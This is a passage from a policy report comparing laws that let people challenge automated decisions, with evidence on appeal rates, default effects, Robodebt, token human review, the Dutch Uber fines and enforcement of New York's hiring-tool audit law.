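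The new law drops many of the original duties. Scace notes that the 2024 Act required users of AI to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, while its replacement focuses mainly on notice and related duties. Organisations also no longer have to carry out impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The burden of finding a faulty decision therefore falls much more on the person it affects, and less on the organisation, than it did under the 2024 Act.

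Colorado's amended AI law keeps part of the right to appeal. EPIC, a privacy group that criticises the new law, says in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that people who receive an adverse decision can correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, have a human review and reconsider the decision. Many of the industries most likely to use these systems are exempt. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so people cannot sue a company that ignores their request.

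Colorado's law covers some decisions that the UK's does not. It applies when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). If a lender's employee gives real thought to each application but relies heavily on a score, the decision falls outside the British safeguards but could fall within Colorado's law, unless the lender is exempt. The attorney general must write detailed rules before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though x.AI's lawsuit could delay that date.

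### China, South Korea and Brazil

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law (2021) covers automated decisions that have a major effect on a person's rights and interests. The affected person can demand an explanation and can refuse to let the organisation decide by automated means alone. The article does not specify what must happen after a refusal, but the organisation would presumably have to involve a human or make no decision.

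South Korea added a similar right to its Personal Information Protection Act in 2023, effective March 2024. People significantly affected by a fully automated decision can refuse it or ask for an explanation. Depending on the request, the organisation must then stop applying the decision, have a human reprocess the case or explain the decision, unless it has a legitimate reason not to. People cannot refuse a decision that rests on consent, a law or the needs of a contract, so a loan applicant would often have only the right to an explanation. These exceptions are close to the three in the EU's Article 22, but in Korea they limit a right of objection instead of lifting a ban.

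Brazil's General Data Protection Law (2018) gives people a right to request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions about their credit profile. The original text required a human reviewer. Amendments removed this requirement, and in 2019 the president vetoed Congress's attempt to restore it. A Brazilian lender can therefore respond to a review request by running the case through software again, which may not help if the software is at fault.

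### The six laws compared

The table shows what each law gives a person whom it covers and whose application a machine has refused or is about to refuse.

| Law | Who must act? | Does the use pause? | Who reviews? | Who can enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | The applicant, after the decision | Not under these articles | A person at the organisation | The regulator, or the applicant in court |
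| California | The applicant, by opting out or, if the business offers this instead, by appealing | An opt-out stops the use for her, but an appeal comes after the decision | A human reviewer, if she appeals | The privacy agency or the attorney general |
| Colorado, from 2027 | The applicant, after an adverse decision | The review comes after the decision | A human, in some cases | The attorney general only |
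| China | The applicant, by refusing | The organisation may not decide by machine alone | Not specified | The authorities, or the applicant in court |
| South Korea | The applicant, by refusing | The organisation must stop applying the decision or have a human redo it, with exceptions | A person, if the organisation reprocesses the case | The regulator, or the applicant in court |
| Brazil | The applicant, after the decision | The review comes after the decision | The organisation, possibly by machine | The regulator, or the applicant in court |

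Under all six laws, an automated decision stands unless the applicant challenges it. The organisation that made the decision usually handles the challenge, so it has some reason to defend its own software. Outside enforcement therefore matters a great deal. In the UK, the regulator (the ICO) can fine an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to provide the safeguards. But the threat of a fine is weak if the regulator doesn't act on complaints. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported in June that critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of them.

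British law lets the police withhold the four safeguards for a few reasons, such as to avoid prejudicing a criminal investigation, since telling a suspect about a decision could warn them. If the police do so, a human must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, even if nobody requests it. Parliament could have required lenders to do the same for every automated refusal. That would protect applicants who don't request a review, but lenders would lose much of the staff time they had hoped to save.

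## How often people object and what happens when they do

In settings with data on how often people challenge decisions, between one in 300 and one in nine of the people or claims refused go to appeal. The share of appeals that succeed ranges from under a third to more than four fifths.

### From injury to claim

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divided the development of a dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. A person names an injury by recognising that something has harmed them, blames by holding somebody responsible, and claims by asking that party to put it right. Their example is shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation and took it for granted that ten years of the job would leave them short of breath. The workers had to see this as a disease before they could blame an employer or a manufacturer, and they had to blame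 someone before they could ask for compensation.

Most injuries never lead to an objection. One refused borrower assumes that she earns too little, so she doesn't recognize the refusal as an injury. Another suspects a mistake but puts it down to her own untidy finances, so she doesn't blame the lender. A third is sure the lender got it wrong but complains only to her sister.

Reformers usually work on the last step, by waiving fees or simplifying forms. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that this could worsen inequality, because it helps people who have already got through the first two steps, and those people may be better off to begin with. They had no measurements to support this suspicion.

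### What a default does to a choice

Some people know about a choice, have an opinion on it and still do nothing. The best-known evidence comes from organ donation. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published an online experiment in which 161 people imagined moving to a new state. Of those told that residents were not donors unless they signed up, 42 per cent chose to donate. Of those told that residents were donors unless they opted out, 82 per cent stayed donors. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79 per cent agreed to donate.

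Changing the answer took one mouse click, so effort explains little of the 40-point gap. People may also read a default as a recommendation, or feel that switching away from it means giving something up. Plans to make objecting effortless, including those that use the AI agents in the earlier cost model, would not remove these two other reasons for staying silent.

The result from the group with no default suggests that many people who stayed silent under the opt-in rule were willing donors. Similarly, many borrowers who don't use a right of objection might still be unwilling, and a lender could not tell by counting objections.

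The gap was even wider between real countries. In the four opt-in countries that Johnson and Goldstein examined, between 4 and 28 per cent of people were registered donors, against 86 per cent or more in the opt-out countries. But a higher registration rate does not necessarily mean more donations. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. Donations from people who had died rose by 7 per cent, which could easily be chance, while donations from living people fell by 29 per cent. In follow-up experiments, people told about an opt-out system were more likely to think that it had already solved the organ shortage.

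The effect may be weak partly because families in all six countries could still refuse, at least at first. Automated lending has no third party who can override the default, so the default should affect outcomes more there than in hospitals.

Researchers disagree about how large default effects are in general. *When and why defaults influence decisions* pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. In a yes-or-no choice, an effect of that size would raise agreement from half to about three quarters. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimated 0.58 standard deviations, but from only 14 observations and with an uncertainty range of 0.17 to 1.00.

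Journals prefer positive results, which inflates averages like these. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this in a large collection of studies on "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented. The correction reduced the estimated average effect from 0.43 to 0.04. The paper called the evidence undecided for the group of nudges that includes defaults. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) replies that the near-zero average follows from an assumption that harmful and helpful effects are spread symmetrically, although 91 per cent of the published estimates are positive. It also notes that an average over very different interventions is a poor guide to any one of them.

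Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, accept that nudges work less well on average than early reviews reported, but still count defaults among the most robust. Of the default studies they cite, 17 per cent found no effect and 3.5 per cent found the opposite of the intended effect. So a legislator can be fairly confident that more people will end up with an option if it is the default, but much less confident about how many more. Few of these studies involve anything as serious as a refused mortgage, which should lead more people to act.

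### Measured uptake and success

US health insurance has some of the best figures, because federal rules make insurers report them. KFF, a health policy research organisation, has analysed them in two reports. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans that people buy for themselves on the federal website, and counts refusals to pay for care that a patient has already had. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private plans, mostly for people over 65, and counts refusals to approve care in advance. It also has figures for traditional Medicare, which the government runs.

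| Setting | Denials | Uptake rate | Appeals that changed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace plans, 2024 | 85 million | 0.3% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7%, wholly or partly |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 72,000 | 6.4% | 28.7% |

Marketplace patients who lose an appeal to their insurer can sometimes take it to an independent reviewer. They did so at least 5,881 times, in about 4 per cent of the appeals they had lost. The rate is low partly because many patients don't know about outside appeals. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34 per cent of marketplace customers knew they had a right to one.

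The marketplace appeal rate of 0.3 per cent is a share of all refused claims, not only those where a patient was wronged. A quarter of the reasons that insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or a missing detail, and a clinic may have filed a new claim and got paid. When an insurer refuses care in advance, the patient is still waiting for an operation or a scan, and a doctor who wants to provide it can appeal for her. That difference probably accounts for much of the gap between 0.3 and 11.5 per cent, although the two markets differ in other ways too.

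Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post must give reasons and allow the user at least six months to complain free of charge. It may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million content moderation decisions since 2024 and that platforms had reversed nearly 50 million, or 30 per cent. Platforms make billions of such decisions a year in the EU, so users challenge at most a few per cent of them. Users can also go to an independent dispute body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies decided against the platform in 52 per cent of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, but a platform does not have to comply.

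Americans contacted credit reporting companies about eight million times in 2011 to object to items in their files, according to the trade magazine F&I and Showroom. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2012) found that the companies resolved only 15 per cent of disputed items themselves. They passed the other 85 per cent to the bank or debt collector that had supplied the data, possibly without the documents that the consumer had posted as proof. A debt collector might therefore have answered a dispute about a paid debt without seeing the receipt.

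### Reversal rates and error rates

The people who appealed Medicare Advantage refusals were not a random sample. They may have had stronger cases, more persistent doctors or more to lose, so the figures do not show that insurers wrongly refused 80.7 per cent of requests.

The figures do set limits. If 11.5 per cent of denials led to an appeal and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded, insurers reversed about 9.3 per cent of all denials:

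0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 0.093

If every reversal corrected a mistake and every failed appeal deserved to fail, between 9.3 and 97.8 per cent of denials were wrong, or about 380,000 to 4 million. The error rate would be at the low end if nobody who stayed silent had a good case, and at the high end if everyone who stayed silent had one. For marketplace plans, the same calculation gives a range of 0.1 to 99.8 per cent.

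Even the lower limit is uncertain, because a reversal doesn't always mean the first refusal was wrong. KFF points out that a request may have lacked paperwork that the doctor supplied on appeal, in which case the first refusal followed the rules. An insurer may also approve a treatment because contesting the appeal would cost more. Conversely, an insurer that reviews its own refusals can uphold a wrong one.

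Independent reviewers could estimate the share of wrong denials much better by examining a random sample. With 1,000 denials, their estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points, however few patients appealed.

The US Federal Trade Commission did something close to this for credit reports. It recruited 1,001 people who matched the general public in demographics and credit scores, and a helper went through their reports with them and encouraged them to dispute errors that mattered. A quarter of participants found a possible error that could affect their score. A fifth got at least one error corrected, and four in five of those who filed a dispute saw some change to their report. Five per cent had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan or insurance.

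Outside the study, few people check their credit reports. Richard Cordray, then the CFPB's director, said in *Prepared Remarks by Richard Cordray* (2012) that about 44 million people, one in five of those with a credit history, did so in a year. If people with errors are no more likely to check than anyone else, four fifths of them won't learn of the errors that year.

The FTC later surveyed 121 participants whose disputes had not gone their way, even with help. Of these, 37 now accepted that the data were right. The other 84 still thought something was wrong, but half of them planned to give up.

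### Robodebt

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows that a formal right of challenge can fail to protect hundreds of thousands of people. The department responsible for welfare payments began the scheme in 2015 and expanded it sharply in 2016, to recover money from people who had supposedly understated their earnings.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office knew only what employers had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. The scheme's software divided that sum evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. For example, a student might earn A$26,000 between July and December, then lose her job and lawfully claim benefits from January to June. The software would assume she had earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing, and calculate a debt.

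Before the scheme, officials looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for records. The software let the department send about 20,000 letters a week. The letters told people to confirm or correct their income, and anyone who didn't reply, or who no longer had payslips from years earlier, could get a debt based on the average. This moved the burden of proof from the department to people who were less able to meet it, since an employer might have closed and some letters went to old addresses.

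Some people challenged their debts and got their own money back, but the scheme continued. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and he repeated this in later cases. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people who received letters did not know about the rulings. When Madeleine Masterton sued in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated and withdrew her debt, so the court had nothing left to decide.

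In November 2019, after Victoria Legal Aid had brought another case, for Deanna Amato, the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averages alone. By the Federal Court's later count, the scheme had raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of that. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

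The software did simple arithmetic, used no machine learning, and had the same fault in every case. A single court ruling against the method in 2016 could have ended its use. Instead, people challenged their debts individually, and the department could concede the cases most likely to set a precedent.

### Who objects

If richer and better-educated people object more, a right of objection will correct the errors in their cases first. For example, Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, used statistical models to value homes for property tax and let owners appeal. The *Chicago Tribune* found in 2017 that the models overvalued cheap homes and undervalued expensive ones, and that appeals made this worse because owners in richer areas appealed more.

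Credit disputes show the opposite pattern. The CFPB found that they were far more common among younger people, people with low credit scores and residents of majority Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. Native Finance's *CFPB Report Finds People of Color and Young Borrowers More Likely* reports that 4.7 per cent of credit card accounts in majority Black areas carried a dispute flag, compared with 2.5 per cent in majority white areas.

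People in majority Black areas may object more often because they have more errors to object to, rather than because they are quicker to object to an error. If their accounts contain errors twice as often, people with an error object at about the same rate in both places. The CFPB also warns that the flags miss some disputes, including any that a company resolves between quarterly snapshots.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues report on credit report disputes* (2021) relays another explanation, which is that people with low scores are refused credit more often and get a notice when they are. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute any errors in it, as the FTC explained in testimony to the US Senate. If this explanation is right, a plain notice at the right moment can prompt complaints from people who would otherwise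 be among the least likely to make them.

There is less evidence on education and language. The CFPB data describe neighbourhoods, so they can't show whether a borrower reads English well or finished school. Some systems formally limit which languages people can use. An independent dispute body under the Digital Services Act needs to work in only one of the EU's 24 official languages, so a Maltese user may have few bodies to choose from.

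### Registers and browser signals

A person can object to many organisations at once if they all have to check the same list. Since 2003, Americans have been able to put their phone numbers on the national Do Not Call Registry, which now holds more than 250 million numbers. Telemarketers must check it at least every 31 days. In a survey taken within a year of the launch, people who had signed up said their sales calls had dropped from about 30 a month to six.

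These were people's own estimates, but errors in them are unlikely to account for all of such a steep fall. Signing up takes a minute and requires no reason, and callers have to check who has objected, which helps explain the fall. The registry does little against fraudsters, who don't check it, and Americans still file about two million complaints a year about unwanted calls.

Browser signals apply the same idea to websites. The first, Do Not Track, let users tell each site that they did not want to be tracked. Most sites ignored it because no law required them to comply, and the group writing a standard for it closed in 2019. A newer signal, Global Privacy Control, is technically similar, but California requires businesses to treat it as a valid request not to sell or share a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused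 it of ignoring the signal, among other things. In September 2025 three states began a joint sweep for businesses that still ignored it.

Most users must still switch the opt-out signal on, so its use still depends on the default. California will require every browser to offer the setting from January 2027, but not to turn it on by default. Apple went further in 2021, when it made iPhone apps ask before tracking people across other companies' apps. Estimates of how many people agreed vary, but most are below half. Many of those who refused had never used the old opt-out setting.

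A register or signal suits objections that need no reasons, such as refusing marketing or automated decisions in general. A person can't use one to tell a lender that a particular debt belongs to somebody else.

### Review without a request

The law could also send some decisions to a second reviewer whether or not anybody asks. Medicare Advantage does this in part, by automatically sending a case to an independent reviewer when an insurer rejects an appeal. Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and marketplace plans do not send these cases automatically.

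KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compared the largest insurers in the three markets in 2025. On non-urgent requests, these insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid and 43 per cent in marketplace plans. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that insurers review a denial more carefully when they know that an outsider will see it next. These figures are consistent with that but don't prove it, because the three markets cover different patients and treatments. Within Medicare Advantage, the reversal rate ranged from 40 per cent at one insurer to over 90 per cent at another.

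This safeguard still applies only after an appeal, so it does nothing for the 88.5 per cent of denials in 2024 that nobody appealed. Reviewing all of those at 20 minutes each would take about 1.2 million hours of staff time a year. A regulator could instead require review of a random sample, plus every case of a type in which reviewers often find mistakes. If Australia's welfare department had been willing to look for the fault in Robodebt, it would have found it by checking a few dozen debts by hand.

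### Representative actions

In a representative action, one claimant or organisation sues for everyone in the same position. Here too, courts can use either of two defaults. Under opt-in rules, the case covers only people who sign up. When the British consumer group Which? sued the retailer JJB Sports in 2007 over football shirts sold at fixed prices, it had signed up about 130 buyers, well under 1 per cent of those who had overpaid. Under opt-out rules, the case covers everyone affected unless they leave.

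Opt-out rules include people in a group lawsuit automatically, but they don't ensure that people collect the money. In a British case about rail fares, the train company Stagecoach agreed to pay up to £25 million, and passengers claimed about £216,000 of it. A 2019 study by FTC staff of 149 American settlements found that, in the median case, 9 per cent of the people who received a notice filed a claim.

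Robodebt went better on this point because the department knew whom it had charged. It refunded most people without waiting for them to apply. An opt-out class action won a further A$112 million, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. A lender also has a record of everyone its software refused, so a court could order it to reconsider all those refusals.

Such cases need a shared injury. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court stopped a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked, because each user would have had to prove their own damage. An EU directive in force since 2023 requires every member state to allow representative actions for consumers, but lets each state choose whether they are opt-in or opt-out. The JJB case suggests that this choice could matter more than anything else in the directive.

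### Appeals drafted by AI

A chatbot can turn a denial letter and a medical record into an appeal within minutes. KFF expects such tools to help patients and doctors contest denials, and several start-ups sell these appeals or give them away. The high success rates they advertise are weak evidence that the tools help, because their customers chose to appeal and 80.7 per cent of Medicare Advantage appeals succeeded in any case. A fair test would give the tool to a random half of a group of people with similar denials, then compare how many in each half appealed and how many won.

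Quality is a concern too. In 2025 the FTC finalised an order against DoNotPay for advertising a "robot lawyer" without ever testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

Companies may also handle objections less well as the number grows. PYMNTS's *Credit Reporting Breakdowns Drive CFPB Complaint Wave* reports that the CFPB received more than 6.6 million complaints in 2025, about 5.8 million of them on credit or consumer reporting, and that the total had roughly doubled each year since 2023. Nobody has shown how much of that growth is due to AI. The CFPB (2023) found that during an earlier, smaller rise in complaints in 2020 and 2021, the three big credit reporting companies closed complaints faster, while two of the three reported fewer staff working on complaints and disputes. Equifax, one of the two, attributed its staff cuts to automation. The CFPB warned that automated handling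 can add to the burden on people trying to use their rights.

A drafting tool also helps only after a patient has decided that her insurer was wrong and gone looking for help, the stage Felstiner and colleagues call claiming. Software that read every letter from her insurer or bank and picked out the doubtful decisions could also help with naming, which is recognising a harm in the first place, but it would need ongoing access to her post and accounts.

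## How far bans are obeyed and enforced

A default ban protects people who never complain, but only if firms obey it. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the expected penalty. On this view, a firm has a financial reason to obey a ban when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the firm will have to pay a penalty, F is the size of the penalty and G is what the firm gains by breaking the ban.

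Suppose an EU lender has a turnover of €500 million and receives 100,000 applications a year. A human decision takes 20 minutes and costs €10 in staff time. If the lender illegally leaves every decision to software, it saves €1 million a year, or €5 million over five years. The maximum fine for breaking Article 22 of the GDPR is the higher of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, which are equal for this lender. It has a financial reason to obey if it thinks the chance of receiving the maximum fine in those five years is above 25 per cent.

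Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 46 per cent of the maximum. At that level, the lender's fine would be €9.2 million, and the chance of being fined would have to exceed 54 per cent for the expected fine to exceed the savings. If the lender also expects to pay the fine five years after making the savings, and can earn 8 per cent a year on the money in the meantime, the required chance rises to about 80 per cent.

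Actual chances are probably much lower. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03 per cent of its data protection cases between 2018 and 2023. Regulators across Europe have announced €7.1 billion in GDPR fines, but close to 40 per cent of that amount has been annulled by courts or is still being challenged by companies. The Dutch figure is not the p in the formula, because many cases involve no serious breach and many breaches never become cases. But if the lender put its chance of a €9.2 million fine at 1 in 100, it would lose €92,000 on average by breaking the ban and gain €5 million.

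The formula leaves out some reasons to obey. A regulator can order the lender to switch the software off, rejected applicants can sue for compensation, and many managers follow the law without calculating anything. The formula also ignores that the lender could keep most of the €5 million more cheaply by having an employee approve whatever the software decides.

### Approval in ten seconds

If an employee spends ten seconds on each of the 100,000 applications, the lender needs about 280 hours of staff time a year instead of 33,000. The lender can then say that a person made every decision, so none was "solely" automated.

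EU regulators anticipated this. Their guidelines require human involvement to be more than "a token review", as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority's draft of March 2025 goes further, saying that reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and must use that power when a case calls for it. An outsider can't easily tell whether they do, because the lender's records will show an employee's name beside each decision whether she studied the file or just clicked "approve".

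Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, argue that it is a mistake to look for human involvement only in the final decision, as the usual reading does. In a process with several stages, software may already have settled the outcome by ranking or scoring people before an official sees the file. They would therefore count a recommendation as a decision if it leads to a particular result for someone. They acknowledge the objection that the word "solely" would then have very little effect. Later that year, the CJEU moved partly towards this view in its ruling on credit scores in OQ's case.

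Official figures on automated decisions depend on how firms classify their own systems. The ICO reports that 1 per cent of British businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10 per cent of large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. Many organisations instead classify their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", which the ICO takes to mean that fully automated decisions are rare because people remain involved in many systems. But firms whose employees approve everything the system recommends would give the same answers, so the 1 per cent figure can't show how many decisions people really make.

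In finance, the number of AI uses that count as automated decision-making depends heavily on the definition. Three quarters of British financial firms said they used AI in 2024, and 55 per cent of their uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent of those were fully autonomous. In a separate survey of businesses that had adopted AI, 84 per cent said they checked its output and 67 per cent that they checked it significantly. Neither survey measured how often a check changed anything.

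### Whether overseers correct the software

In 2022 the legal and technology scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty software look acceptable without fixing it. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their staff can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

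Later experiments mostly support his doubts. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a study in which 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from software. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In a University of Washington experiment published the same year, 528 people chose between candidates for 16 jobs. They picked white and non-white candidates about equally often when they had no AI advice, but when the advice was severely biased they followed it about 90 per cent of the time.

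People in such experiments have little at stake. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, followed real judges, who saw a computer's risk assessment in some bail cases but not others. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in 2025 that the assessments did not make the judges' decisions more accurate. The judges generally did better than the algorithm would have alone, so they were not just copying it. But they also had more time and authority than a clerk with several hundred loan files to clear in a day.

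A regulator could test a lender's human involvement by checking how often its reviewers change the software's decisions. Suppose the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and a careful reviewer would catch half of the errors. In 1,000 files, the reviewer should change about 25 decisions. If she has changed none, either the software is much better than the regulator thinks or she isn't reviewing. The regulator could find out which by planting files with obvious mistakes, as airports insert images of weapons into the X-rays their screeners check.

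### Uber and Ola in the Dutch courts

Amsterdam's courts have examined this kind of human involvement in detail, because the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola are legally based in the Netherlands. Several drivers sued Uber after it closed their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber replied that a specialist team had looked at each case. In March 2021 the district court accepted this and found no breach of Article 22. In April 2023 the appeal court disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown what its employees had done or how qualified they were. The court thought their part had been little more than symbolic.

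The appeal court expected Uber to prove that the human involvement was real. The drivers could not have proved the opposite, since they had never seen the team at work.

In the case about Ola's automated deductions from drivers' earnings, the appeal court later ordered the company to explain other automated assessments, including a score for the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

These rulings directly helped only the drivers who had sued, and the help came slowly. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber still hadn't given two drivers the explanation they were owed, and that it had incurred €584,000 in penalty payments.

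### The €825 million fine

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision of 17 August 2026. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, calls it the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR.

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber for breaching two articles of the GDPR, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published on 8 October. The AP found that Uber had broken the ban in Article 22 by deactivating drivers' accounts automatically between 2018 and 2022, and had breached Article 13 by telling drivers too little about these decisions. Suspected fraud led to temporary deactivation, while low customer ratings could lead to temporary or permanent deactivation. The AP did not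 say how much of the fine was for each breach. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority (CNIL), the deciding factor under Article 22 was "the complete absence of human intervention".

Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed. It says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The appeal may therefore depend, as the earlier lawsuits did, on what Uber's employees did before the company closed an account.

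If Uber's figure of 126 low-rating cases is right, automating them can't have saved it much. If each proper review took an hour of staff time costing €50, reviewing them all would have cost €6,300. The fraud cases may have been far more numerous, but even a 1 in 1,000 chance of an €825 million fine has an expected cost of €825,000. A company that expected such a fine would probably have paid for the reviews. In 2018, however, no regulator had imposed a large fine under Article 22, and lawyers still disagreed on whether it was a ban. The fine is more likely to influence companies that now know about it than the prospect of one was to influence Uber at the time.

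The fine also came six years after the complaint that led to it. In 2020 a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the CNIL on behalf of 171 French drivers. The CNIL passed the case to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. The same complaint had already led to Dutch fines of €10 million over information for drivers and €290 million over data transfers to the United States, both of which Uber is contesting. The AP could act without an objection to each deactivation, and the fine covers a practice that affected many more people than the 171. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, whose group PersonalData.io helped the drivers obtain their data, told Sterling that it was preparing a class action for compensation, since the drivers receive nothing from the fine.

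Regulators also enforce Article 22 without fines. In September 2025, Austria's regulator found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful, according to PPC Land. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that had run automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes. Such an order may cost a company little, but it ends the practice that the ban is meant to prevent.

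These cases don't show how many firms obey Article 22. Measuring that would require inspecting firms that nobody has complained about.

### New York's ban on unaudited hiring tools

Researchers came closer to doing this in New York City. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for racial and gender bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The law is a default ban with one exception, which employers can trigger themselves by paying for an audit.

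In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as jobseekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had an audit report.

The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. An employer without an audit might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation applies. The study's term for this is "null compliance". The students also did not apply for jobs, so they may have missed notices that were emailed to candidates only after they applied.

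The definition leaves employers many ways to use such software without falling under the law. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law doesn't apply to an employer that gives the score a weight of 30 per cent and the interview and the CV 35 per cent each, although the score could still decide who gets many of the jobs. A competitor that gave the same software's score a weight of 40 per cent would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

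Obeying the law can also be riskier than ignoring it. An audit must report how often the tool selects people from each group, but the law sets no minimum. American regulators use a rule of thumb that a group may be facing discrimination if its selection rate is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. An employer that publishes such a result gives its rejected candidates evidence for a lawsuit. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit but did not publish it. Of the 386 such ratios in the published reports, only nine were below four fifths.

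Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 116 audits covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, although the law does not cover all such software. Many audits also had gaps in their data, which can distort the results. For example, if a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's rate is four fifths of the men's. If the tool also rejected 20 women who had not stated their sex, the true rate for women is one in three and the ratio falls to two thirds.

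The city department responsible for the law did little to find violations and mostly waited for complaints. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. When the Comptroller's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75 per cent never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

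The top fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If an audit costs $10,000, an employer has a financial reason to buy one when it sees more than a 1.8 per cent chance of paying the top fine for a full year. If all 17 problems were real and the department found only one, a review had about a 6 per cent chance of catching any given problem. At that rate, the audit would be worth buying only if the employer faced more than a 31 per cent chance of review each year. The department looked at 32 companies in two years. The law doesn't specify whether the fine applies per tool, per job or per applicant, so the real maximum could be much higher.

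The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, ask companies to demonstrate their tools. A demonstration might show what the software does, but not how much weight a manager gives the score.

### The practices banned by the AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain practices outright throughout the EU and has applied since 2 February 2025. Most of the bans contain a condition that a company could use to argue that its product is not covered.

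| The Act forbids | The ban doesn't cover |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, so that they act against their interests | Cases where significant harm is unlikely |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour or character | Scores that lead only to proportionate treatment in the setting the data came from |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Software that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime |
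| Collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV for a recognition database | Targeted collection |
| Inferring emotions from biometric data at work or in education | Medical and safety uses, and analysis of written text |
| Using biometric data to infer someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation | Some sorting of lawfully acquired images |
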